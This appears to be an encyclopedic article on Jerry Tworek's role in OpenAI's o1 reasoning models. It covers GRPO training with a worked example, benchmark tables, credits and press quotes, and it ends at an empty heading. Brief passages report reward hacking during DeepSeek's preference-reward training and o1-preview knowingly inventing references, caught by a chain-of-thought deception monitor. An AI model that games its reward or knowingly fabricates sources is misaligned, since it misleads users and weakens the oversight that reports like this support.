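# Jerry Tworek's role in OpenAI's o1 reasoning models and public statements about them

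## How o1 was trained and how it differed from earlier GPT models

The AI researcher Jerry Tworek led the OpenAI team behind o1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of the model on 12 September 2024. It scored far above the company's earlier GPT models in mathematics and programming, and other laboratories soon built models in a similar way, using reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning.

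### Pre-training and human feedback

OpenAI trained its earlier GPT models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The second stage is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers and a separate model learns from their choices to predict which answer people would prefer. That prediction serves as the reward.

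OpenAI confirmed both stages in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) but withheld nearly everything else, including the model's size, data and training details. It did publish one result that is useful for comparing GPT-4 with o1. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 did as well on average before RLHF as after it. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pre-training. The later training improved its factual accuracy and made it behave more as OpenAI wanted.

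Before o1, users could ask a GPT model to think step by step. The model would then write out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer, and this often improved the result. With o1, OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to the chain of thought itself.

### Reinforcement learning on chains of thought

OpenAI has not published the algorithm it used to train o1. Its research post at the launch, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), only outlines how large-scale reinforcement learning teaches the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one fails. The best-documented method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1, and then used it for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. The procedure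 described below is DeepSeek's, and o1's may differ.

Training begins with a problem whose answer a machine can check, such as how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5 (400). The model writes several chains of thought for the same problem, with enough randomness that they differ. A verifier, a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct, then supplies the reward. DeepSeek's verifier grades only the result, not the reasoning that led to it. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the reference answer and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it runs the code against test cases.

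Suppose the model writes eight chains and three of them end in 400. One of the other five subtracts the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 5, forgets to add back the multiples of 10, and ends in 301. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so the group average is 3/8, or 0.375. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an "advantage" by comparing it with that average and dividing by the standard deviation of the group:

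$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct chain gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong chain gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. The update then makes the three correct chains more probable and the five wrong ones less probable.

Every token in a chain gets the same advantage. If one of the correct chains contains a mistake halfway through, followed by text that identifies the mistake and starts again, that text gets +1.29 along with everything else. A lucky guess also gets +1.29, which is a weakness of scoring only the outcome. DeepSeek also tried scoring each step separately in *DeepSeekMath*, but dropped that approach for R1.

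The size of the signal depends on how hard the problem is for the model at that moment. If one chain in eight is correct, that chain would get about +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all eight are correct, or none are, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A useful training set therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

The full objective adds two brakes. For a group of $G$ chains, training maximises

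$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big]$$

where $\rho_i$ is the chain's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range, so that one batch of samples cannot move the model too far. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek gave it a very small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

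Instead of using a group average, the older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict from a partial answer how the whole will score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that long chains make this prediction very hard, since the model may later contradict what it wrote early on. GRPO saves memory by dropping the second network, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it often needs far more samples per problem. The choice of algorithm may matter less than it appears. When DeepSeek compared the two on a small model, PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting but nearly caught up after careful tuning. OpenAI has not disclosed its update rule, but its undisclosed training problems, verifiers and quantities of compute would probably reveal more about how o1 was trained.

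### DeepSeek-R1, the fullest public account

DeepSeek first described R1 in that January 2025 paper and then in a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). Together the two papers are the fullest public account of this kind of training. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that its openness was "a very welcome precedent".

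Its cleanest experiment produced a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a pre-trained model, skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written examples and trained it with GRPO, using 32 problems per step and 16 chains per problem. The reward covered correct answers and putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the majority answer of 16 samples raised it to 86.7%.

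The chains also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without any instruction to lengthen them, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues presented this as the model developing its own strategies. The engineers also contributed by doubling the maximum chain length at step 8,200, which they credited with a jump in both accuracy and length.

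It is harder to say how much of the reasoning ability RL created and how much it drew out of the pre-trained model. A score of 15.6% is an average of two or three correct answers in sixteen attempts at each AIME problem, so the verifier had correct chains of reasoning to reward from the start. DeepSeek acknowledged that its pre-training data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had generated. It concluded that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute bring it out.

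R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, ran RL, fine-tuned again on a broader set that included ordinary writing, and finished with a second round of RL. The first step lowered the AIME score to 59.0% at an early checkpoint, and later stages raised it to 79.8%. DeepSeek put the cost of all this at $294,000 in rented computing time, excluding the base model, which it already had.

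R1's 79.8% compares with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1, a number DeepSeek took from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. R1 scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much lower on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). The result shows that rewarding correct final answers can bring a strong base model to o1's level in competition mathematics, but it does not establish that OpenAI trained o1 this way.

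R1 also showed the method's limits. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because it could not easily check them. For open-ended requests, it instead used a learned model of preferences, as in RLHF, and found that too much training against it led to reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits flaws in the scoring. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

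### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's main technical disclosure was a pair of charts showing that o1's accuracy on the AIME rises with the amount of RL and with test-time compute, the computation a model spends on a question after training, for example by writing a longer chain of thought. Both charts have compute on a logarithmic axis, so equal gains in accuracy required multiplying the compute each time. OpenAI said the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those of pre-training, but did not say what they are. The charts do not show absolute amounts of compute, and an outsider could not have reproduced them.

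Later results fit the first chart. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that an early version of o3, o1's successor, reached a rating of 2,724 on the programming-contest site Codeforces after further RL, compared with 1,673 for o1. OpenAI had also built a version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with a hand-designed procedure for choosing among thousands of candidate programs. That version scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. A later o3 checkpoint scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold, using a much simpler selection rule. This checkpoint had learned to write slow but reliable programs and check its faster ones against them. OpenAI made these measurements on its own models, and o3 may have differed from o1 in more than the amount of RL.

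OpenAI did not show users o1's raw chain of thought. They saw a summary written by a model and, as *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) noted, a count of the hidden tokens. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor the chain for signs of manipulation, which meant not training it on company policy or user preferences, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited competitive advantage. DeepSeek published R1's chains four months later, so hiding o1's did not protect the general idea for long.

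### The launch results

In the launch post, OpenAI (2024) compared the new series with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model of the time. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems and "the reasoning model" 83%. The new models also reached the 89th percentile on Codeforces. The exam was the AIME, and the appendix to the research post shows which model earned what:

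| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 (then unreleased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, majority answer of 64 samples | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024, single sample | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces percentile | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), single sample | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

Both widely quoted AIME figures are majority votes over 64 samples per problem, a detail the launch post left out. The 83% on AIME and the 89th percentile on Codeforces are results for o1, which was not yet available outside OpenAI. The launch post attributed them to "the next model update", but a quick reader could easily have credited them to o1-preview, the model on sale. For someone who asked ChatGPT a question once that day, the relevant AIME comparison was 44.6% for o1-preview against 9.3% for GPT-4o. The text of the research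 post gives GPT-4o's average as 12%, which matches neither figure in its appendix. On Codeforces, OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem.

The smaller gap is still very large. Epoch AI, an outside research group, also found a large gap on mock AIME exams, where o1-preview scored 31% and GPT-4o scored 6%.

OpenAI said GPT-4o would be "more capable in the near term" for many common cases, since o1-preview could not browse the web or accept files and images. Developers had no function calling, which lets a model operate other software, and subscribers were initially limited to 30 messages a week. Human raters who compared answers without knowing which model had written them preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. One would expect roughly this result if the training had emphasized problems with checkable answers,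 though OpenAI did not offer that explanation.

Reasoning models in late 2026 are far ahead of o1. By May of that year, Epoch AI ranked o1-preview 151st of 247 models, down from second of 71 at its release, and the best score on the mock AIME papers had reached 100%. OpenAI has withdrawn o1-preview and o1-mini, the smaller model launched beside it, from its API. The training method is still in use. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines rewards from running code with extra computation at test time, although the larger of its two models received only supervised fine-tuning.

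## What the credits and other records show about Tworek's role

The best evidence that Jerry Tworek led the research on o1 is a credits page from OpenAI, which employed him. The page, headed *OpenAI o1 Contributions*, lists about 170 people under "Reasoning Research" and sorts them into leadership, foundational contributors, core contributors and contributors. The seven people in the leadership group are Jakub Pachocki, Jerry Tworek, Liam Fedus, Lukasz Kaiser, Mark Chen, Szymon Sidor and Wojciech Zaremba. Only Tworek's name has "overall" in brackets after it.

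### Reading the contributions page

OpenAI sorted the names by first name, so their order has no significance. Only one word distinguishes Tworek from the other six, and OpenAI does not define it. It most likely means that he was in charge of the research as a whole, while the others led parts of it or supervised it from higher up.

The list of executive leaders gives this reading some support. OpenAI put "organization" in brackets after three of the eight names, so a bracketed word seems to mark a kind of responsibility. Pachocki and Chen are on both the executive and research lists, while Tworek is only on the research list. This suggests that he ran the project and answered to people above him, including Sam Altman, Mira Murati and Bob McGrew, then the head of research. OpenAI named eight other people as safety leads for o1, and Tworek is on none of the safety lists.

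The 21 foundational contributors make it hard to credit o1 to any one person. They include Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who left the company in May 2024, four months before the launch, and Noam Brown, who had earlier built poker-playing AI. The page doesn't define "foundational" either, though it presumably covers people whose early work was essential to the project. The page shows that OpenAI put Tworek at the head of the research, but not who first proposed reinforcement learning on chains of thought, who designed the algorithm, or how much of Tworek's job was technical rather than managerial.

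### Tworek's own description and the press's

Tworek makes nearly the same claim in *Jerry Tworek's Homepage*, saying he led the team that researched how to train language models to reason with RL. In the next sentence, he uses "we" to describe training and releasing o1. By contrast, he claims to have "conducted all stages of research" for GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant of June 2021, and to have trained the model himself.

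Tworek is fairly careful in the homepage claims that an outsider can check, which is a reason to take the o1 entry at face value even though homepages are almost always self-promotional. The dblp bibliography's page *Jerry Tworek* lists him second of 58 authors on the 2021 paper about Codex, OpenAI's first family of programming models, and he calls himself "one of the primary contributors" to it. He is sixth of 25 authors on a 2022 paper on text and code embeddings, and says only that some of his work helped the team.

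Journalists described Tworek's role more loosely when he left OpenAI in January 2026. The Financial Times, in a report republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), wrote that he "led its efforts on the 'reasoning' of AI models", without naming o1. TechBriefly's summary of that report changed this to "led development of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model". That wording is close to what OpenAI's credits support, but the Financial Times did not write it, and the two articles are not independent sources. "Development" also includes the safety, infrastructure and product work that OpenAI credited to other people.

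The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* placed Tworek in "the core group" behind o1 and o3, which understates his role, since OpenAI had marked him as overall leader. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years*, went further than the record supports by saying he led the original Codex research. Mark Chen is the first author of the Codex paper, and Tworek claims on his homepage to have played a primary part in it, not to have led it.

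### From code to mathematics

Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about thirty employees, and first worked on a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube. That project trained a neural network by RL in simulation and then transferred it to a physical hand. Ilge Akkaya, later one of o1's foundational contributors, also worked on it.

McGrew said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that a project to teach GPT-3 to program began in January 2020, as soon as OpenAI had seen what the model could do. He did not say who began it. Tworek says on the homepage that he started OpenAI's research into training large language models on code, which is compatible with McGrew's account.

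The Codex paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a test that grades a generated program by running it. DeepSeek later used the same kind of check as a reward for R1. In a 2026 talk, Tworek traced a progression from code models and HumanEval to reinforcement learning, tool use and test-time compute, according to the organiser's summary, AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation, Auto-research is moving from benchmarks to real-world*.

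The second 2021 paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, is closer to o1 in subject, but Tworek is further down the author list, eighth of twelve. The team had a language model write many solutions to a school maths problem, trained a verifier to estimate which were correct, and submitted the solution with the highest score. Using more compute at test time therefore improved accuracy, as it later did with o1. The big difference from o1 is that the verifier only picked among finished solutions, and its scores were not used to train the model that wrote them.

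On his homepage, Tworek claims only about this work that some ideas from teaching models to program could also apply to maths. The paper's first two authors, Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, became foundational contributors to o1, and three of the other ten (Chen, Kaiser and Tworek) became research leaders on it. A good part of the group that would run o1 was therefore already working together in 2021 on maths problems with checkable answers.

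The dblp bibliography lists no publications by Tworek between July 2022 and February 2025, a gap that covers the whole period in which OpenAI turned these ideas into o1 and released it.

### Q*, Strawberry and who remembers what

The remaining evidence is mostly people's recollections, including those about the names. The link between o1 and "Strawberry" is solid, since Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg on launch day that OpenAI used the name internally. Hunter Lightman, another foundational contributor, explained its origin in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded soon after the release. As far as he could tell, someone needed a code name and someone in the room was eating strawberries. It had nothing to do with the popular test of asking a chatbot how many r's the word contains. Brown said the researchers worried that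 the name had leaked when they saw that test spreading online.

There is less evidence for the earlier name, Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). In the notes to Core Memory's podcast interview with Tworek, *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), the hosts wrote that he "worked on Q* before it was Strawberry before it was o1". The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* repeats the sequence, but that article is about the same episode. On the Sequoia podcast, a host mentioned Q-star and the conversation moved on. The sequence is probably right, since the Core Memory hosts had just spent more than an hour with Tworek, but the wording is theirs rather than his.

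Colleagues disagree somewhat about where the work began, perhaps because it began in several places. McGrew recalled early experiments with test-time compute around 2020 and said OpenAI "really started developing the idea of reasoning" in 2021. Lightman joined in 2022 and worked on MathGen, a team teaching models to solve high-school competition problems, according to a TechCrunch article reposted as Kowatek's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*. A reworded version, All Global News' *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, adds that after the advances of 2023 OpenAI set up an "Agents" team under Daniel Selsam, whose work contributed to o1. That version names Sutskever, Chen and Pachocki among the project's key leaders, but not Tworek.

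That omission is the fact hardest to reconcile with the simple account that Tworek led o1, though people's claims to have led a project often differ from journalists' lists for mundane reasons. The article's list is not exhaustive, and it names the three people with the most senior titles. OpenAI's credits list Selsam and Sutskever among the foundational contributors and put Tworek in overall charge. The credits are the better source on formal responsibility, while the article is more useful as evidence that o1 drew on more than one team.

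Brown, Lightman and Akkaya did not describe o1 as one person's invention either. Brown said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that years of research went into o1 and that much of it did not work. He and others had debated how to get a model to notice its mistakes and try another approach. Eventually they decided to at least try letting it think for longer as a baseline, and the behaviour appeared largely by itself. Lightman credited Brown with repeatedly pressing that point.

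Lightman's doubts ended when a model trained with the new method beat all the special-purpose systems his colleagues had built for maths. In its chains of thought, he saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong, and go back to look for another approach. He had not expected a system that only predicts the next token to do that. Akkaya, who had joined OpenAI to work on robotics, said the approach had not been obvious to her for a long time.

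In August 2026, Tworek recalled that Pachocki assigned GPUs, the processors on which OpenAI trains its models, to the early experiments before o1 had a name. This is one participant's memory from about two years after the launch, but it fits the other accounts. Brown remembered that much of OpenAI's leadership believed something in this direction had to work and kept investing through the early setbacks. Pachocki also appears on both the research and executive lists, which is consistent with his being able to supply computing power as well as advice. If Tworek's memory is accurate, Pachocki was an early sponsor of the work, though that wouldn't establish whose idea the experiments were.

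Such sponsorship matters a lot at OpenAI. By early 2026, the Financial Times reported, researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project. Several people close to the company said that researchers working on anything other than language models often got too few to test an idea. Chen denied that long-term research had suffered and said it still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment.

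### o3, Codex and GPT-5

OpenAI's credits for o1's successor give much less detail about who did what. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) ends with a single alphabetical list of hundreds of contributors, without their roles. The list includes Altman as well as four of o1's seven research leaders (Tworek, Pachocki, Kaiser and Chen). Tworek is also one of 23 people named, again alphabetically, as authors on OpenAI's 2025 competitive programming paper, which tested an early version of o3.

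On his homepage, Tworek describes o3 as a continuation of the o1 research at larger scale. OpenAI said it had increased both training and test-time compute another tenfold and that performance was still improving. The company also used RL to teach o3 when to search the web, run code or use other tools. McGrew said the researchers had wanted this while they were training o1, but it was hard to build and took about six more months. There is good evidence that o3 grew out of the project Tworek led and that he worked on o3. His place in OpenAI's list is not enough to show that he led o3 as well.

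Tworek again uses the plural for the products that followed, writing that "we" trained and deployed the Codex of May 2025 on top of o3. Despite the name, this Codex was a new product, an agent that works in the cloud and proposes changes to a software project, with many copies running in parallel. The homepage also lists ChatGPT Agent, a July 2025 system that uses the technology behind o3 to operate a computer and a web browser.

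The one-sentence entry for GPT-5, released in August 2025, describes its reasoning model as "heavily based on o3" but does not specify what Tworek did on it. He is listed last of 19 authors on *GDPval*, an October 2025 paper that tests models on economically valuable work. Many fields list the senior author last, and this list is not alphabetical, so he may well have been the senior author.

### Departure

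Tworek announced on 5 January 2026 that he was leaving to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". People close to him told the Financial Times that his requests for computing power and staff had been rejected and that he had been in a stand-off with Pachocki, who reportedly thought the company's existing language-model approach was more promising. Tworek then founded Core Automation, and by that summer AGI House was introducing him as Core Automation's chief executive.

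## What Tworek said at the September 2024 launch

Tworek said very little in public when OpenAI released o1. Nearly all his confirmed words come from an interview with Kylie Robison of The Verge for her launch-day article, *OpenAI releases o1, its first model with ‘reasoning’ abilities*.

### The Verge interview

Robison quoted Tworek as saying that OpenAI had trained o1 with "a completely new optimization algorithm" and a dataset made specially for it. He also said, "We have noticed that this model hallucinates less," meaning that it presents fewer false statements as fact, but added that "we can't say we solved hallucinations."

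Robison also paraphrased Tworek as saying that o1's training was fundamentally different from that of its predecessors, though "fundamentally different" may not be his wording. She added that OpenAI was being vague about the details. A week later, the newsletter Travis Media repeated the paraphrase but called the algorithm new rather than "completely new".

Other outlets ran the quotations the same day or soon after. Tangermann's *OpenAI Just Released Its Long-Awaited “Strawberry” Model* and Tarantola's *OpenAI’s advanced ‘Project Strawberry’ model has finally arrived* both credited them to The Verge. These articles help confirm what The Verge printed, but neither reporter appears to have interviewed Tworek.

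Directly after quoting Tworek in her article, Robison wrote that OpenAI had taught earlier GPT models to mimic patterns in their training data, whereas it trained o1 to solve problems on its own through reinforcement learning. She did not attribute this passage to Tworek, although it is easy to mistake for his because it reads like an explanation of his quotation.

Robison's sentence also oversimplifies a little, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on GPT-4 as well, in the form of RLHF. But the distinction behind it is real. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* explained o1 through the difference between imitation learning, in which a model copies examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts. A model that only copies good solutions sees few examples of someone recovering from a mistake, so one early error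 can ruin a long answer. With reinforcement learning, the model makes many mistakes in training and can earn reward for recovering from them.

### What a "completely new optimization algorithm" could mean

Strictly speaking, an optimization algorithm is the rule that turns a training signal into changes in a model's parameters, but researchers also use the term loosely for a whole training method. Tworek could have meant any of several things, some much more surprising than others.

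He may have meant a new update rule, as GRPO was for DeepSeek. Or OpenAI may have kept a familiar rule and applied far more reinforcement learning to long chains of thought that the model wrote itself. The reward could also have been new. For example, replacing the model of human preferences with a program that checks answers could produce a very different system, even if the equations of an older algorithm such as PPO stayed the same. Only the new update rule would be a new optimization algorithm in the strict sense.

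OpenAI's publications don't show which of the three readings is correct. In its research post, OpenAI referred to "our large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and called the training process "highly data-efficient". Both phrases are compatible with all three readings. The o1 system card, a safety-testing report that OpenAI (2024) published on 5 December, says only that the company used large-scale reinforcement learning.

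OpenAI's short launch film, *Building OpenAI o1*, offers weak evidence that the company used reinforcement learning in a new way. In VoiceTube's automatic transcript, one team member remembers putting more computing power into reinforcement learning than before and seeing the model produce coherent chains of thought. Another says the obvious way to teach reasoning would be to have people write out their thinking and train on that, but that a model surprisingly did even better by using reinforcement learning to generate and improve its own chains. Nobody in the transcript mentions a new update rule, and neither does Tworek on his homepage. But OpenAI was keeping its methods secret and was unlikely to disclose an algorithm in a promotional film.

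Outsiders had to guess how o1 worked. Soon after the launch, Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* attributed the model to long reasoning chains and a lot of reinforcement learning, and that description has held up well. It also said that o1 was "doing an online search for the user", a much more specific claim that OpenAI's disclosures did not establish.

DeepSeek's R1 later matched o1 in competition mathematics with an algorithm that was public before o1 came out, which is the best reason to doubt that o1 needed a secret update rule. OpenAI may still have used a new rule. Tworek's claim is most plausible if "completely new" means new compared with how OpenAI had trained its GPT models. Whether the underlying mathematics was new remains untested.

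The statement about the dataset has slightly better support. OpenAI's system card lists "custom datasets developed in-house" among the data for o1 and o1-mini, along with non-public archives obtained through partnerships and public material such as scientific literature. But the card puts all of this under pre-training and does not describe the more interesting data, which would be the problems OpenAI used for reinforcement learning and the answers or tests that determined the reward. Tworek may well have meant those problems, since someone has to find or write ones of the right difficulty.

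### Whether o1 hallucinated less

Tworek's statement about hallucinations is much easier to test. In the system card, OpenAI reported results on two sets of questions designed to provoke false answers. SimpleQA has about four thousand factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people. The table shows percentages. The "neither" rows are 100 minus the other two figures, and presumably consist mostly of questions the model declined to answer.

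| Test and outcome | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: correct | 38 | 42 | 47 | 9 | 7 |
| SimpleQA: hallucinated | 61 | 44 | 44 | 90 | 60 |
| SimpleQA: neither | 1 | 14 | 9 | 1 | 33 |
| PersonQA: correct | 50 | 55 | 55 | 28 | 20 |
| PersonQA: hallucinated | 30 | 23 | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| PersonQA: neither | 20 | 22 | 25 | 20 | 53 |

On both tests, each o1 model hallucinated less than the GPT-4o model of similar size. Tworek's claim that o1 "hallucinates less" was therefore correct by OpenAI's own measurements, including for o1-preview, the model people could use the day he said it.

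Part of the improvement seems to have come from answering fewer questions, though. On SimpleQA, o1-preview's hallucination rate was 17 percentage points below GPT-4o's, but its share of correct answers was only 4 points higher. The other 13 points apparently came from giving no answer. Not answering accounts for all of o1-mini's gain. It got slightly fewer questions right than GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% of the answers it gave were wrong, almost the same as for GPT-4o-mini, but it attempted far fewer questions. That is still useful, because a user is usually better off with "I don't know" than with an invented fact.

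On both tests, o1-preview and o1 gave more correct answers than GPT-4o, which complicates another of Robison's own statements, that o1 was worse than GPT-4o on factual knowledge about the world. Her description fits o1-mini better.

Tworek was more careful than some of the coverage. Xataka On's *o1 Doesn’t ‘Reason’ and Isn’t an AGI* said in its full headline that o1 addressed chatbots' major issue, hallucinations, and promised readers a "guarantee" that the model had checked its answer. King of Computer Media's *Logical reasoning and application cases of OpenAI o1, the new ChatGPT model* (2024) took o1's ability to count the r's in "strawberry" as a sign that it greatly reduced hallucinations. But while a model can recount letters or redo a calculation, rereading its answer can't supply a fact it never learned, such as a person's birthday.

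OpenAI had GPT-4o read about 100,000 of o1-preview's chains of thought and final answers to look for deception. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of them. In 43 cases, or 0.04%, o1-preview had made something up and its chain of thought suggested that it was aware of this. OpenAI found that this happened mostly when users asked for articles, books or websites that the model couldn't look up. In one conversation about X-ray equipment, o1-preview supplied a list of papers even though its chain of thought suggested that it knew it couldn't find references. OpenAI searched for the first paper and couldn't find it.

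The 0.04% is not comparable with the 44% on SimpleQA. It excludes every case in which the model was wrong without any sign of knowing it, and the prompts were synthetic rather than real conversations or questions chosen for difficulty. The monitor was also only 92% accurate on a small validation set, so it may have missed cases. Even so, the examples are enough to justify Tworek's statement that "we can't say we solved hallucinations".

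### Whether the improvement lasted

Tworek's remark that o1 hallucinated less described what the team had noticed about that model, and he did not predict that the improvement would continue. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, Futurism, citing TechCrunch, reported that they hallucinated substantially more than earlier models, even though o3 came from scaling up the same line of research.

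InfoQ (2025) reported a later OpenAI comparison in which the error rate was 75% for o4-mini and 26% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, a small reasoning model from the GPT-5 family. These look like SimpleQA results. If so, o4-mini's error rate was higher than o1-mini's (60%) but lower than GPT-4o-mini's (90%), and GPT-5-thinking-mini's was far lower than all three.

Much of the gain again came from the model declining to answer. InfoQ quoted a Hacker News commenter who noted that the newer model would say "I don't know" to more than half the questions, and who doubted that anyone would use such a system. On those numbers, it was also wrong on more than half of the questions it did attempt. The objection is too strong, since these questions are deliberately hard and most people ask easier ones, but it does show why an error rate means little without the share of questions the model answered.

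OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* blames part of the problem on tests that count only correct answers. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of guessing correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing has an expected score of $p$ and declining has a score of 0, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead costs a point, the expected score of a guess is

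$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

and guessing pays only when $p$ is above one half. Someone guessing a stranger's birthday has a chance of about 1 in 365, which is worth taking under the first rule and foolish under the second.

The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward, like DeepSeek's for mathematics, which gives a model no incentive to decline a question it can't answer. But the o1 models declined to answer SimpleQA questions more often than GPT-4o did, so this kind of reward doesn't easily explain o3's hallucinations. OpenAI may have rewarded caution elsewhere in o1's training, or longer reasoning may have helped the model recognize questions it couldn't answer. It's impossible to tell which without knowing the rewards used for either model.

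OpenAI still made much the same concession a year after Tworek's interview. After the release of GPT-5, the company wrote in a post quoted by Futurism that hallucinations "remain a fundamental challenge for all large language models".

### Other appearances at the launch

Xataka On reported that Tworek also presented one of OpenAI's demonstration videos, but did not quote him from it. The video shows o1 solving a logic puzzle, which King of Computer Media reproduced: A princess is as old as the prince will be when she is twice as old as he was when her age was half the sum of their present ages. How old are they?

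Tangermann reported that The Verge saw o1 spend 30 seconds on a puzzle about the ages of a prince and princess. Let her present age be $P$ and his be $Q$. $(P-Q)/2$ years ago, her age was half the sum of their present ages, and he was $(3Q-P)/2$. She will be twice that age, $3Q-P$, when he is $4Q-2P$. In the puzzle, this last figure equals her present age, so $P = 4Q - 2P$, or $3P = 4Q$. Any pair of ages in the ratio 4 to 3 works, such as 40 and 30. The puzzle suits o1 well because the difficulty is in keeping track of the steps and the answer is easy to check. A single puzzle chosen by OpenAI is weak evidence of how reliable o1 was in general.

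It is unclear whether Tworek speaks in *Building OpenAI o1*. VoiceTube's transcript does not name the speakers, so the remark about putting more computing power into reinforcement learning could have come from him or any of several colleagues.

There are no confirmed posts by Tworek on X about o1 from September to December 2024. Press coverage drew on other people's X posts. Xataka On, for example, quoted Altman and the AI critic Gary Marcus. Tworek's colleagues gave the longer public explanations that autumn. Brown, Lightman and Akkaya spoke on Sequoia Capital's podcast, and three researchers other than Tworek presented o1 at an OpenAI forum event in October. The hosts of Core Memory later described Tworek as someone who "never really sought the limelight", which may be enough to explain why he was less visible.

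## What Tworek said in later interviews about reinforcement learning and reasoning

Tworek gave his first podcast interview as OpenAI's vice president of research in October 2025, thirteen months after the o1 launch. He told the host, Matt Turck, that pre-training and RL together were the right route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. Three months later, he had left the company and was saying that this approach lacked something important.

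### What a model does when it thinks

The show notes for The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025) list the topics discussed, and Kowalski's *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism* describes Tworek's answers more fully. Kowalski mostly paraphrases, so the ideas are easier to attribute to Tworek than the exact words.

Tworek compared a model's reasoning to a person's. Both involve searching for an answer that isn't yet known, which may require calculating, looking something up or learning something. A model can express this process in ordinary language, as a chain of thought, because its pre-training included so much human writing.

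Longer thinking tends to give better answers, but OpenAI found that most users dislike waiting. So it let them choose between more and less reasoning, while its researchers tested rules of thumb for balancing answer quality against waiting time automatically. Tworek also said that models inside OpenAI could work on a problem for half an hour, an hour or longer, and that the harder question was how to build a product around that.

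This explains how OpenAI allocates thinking time, but not what makes a model stop thinking. OpenAI's models may have learned in training when to stop, as DeepSeek's did, though Kowalski reports no comment from Tworek about this.

### Why RL needs pre-training

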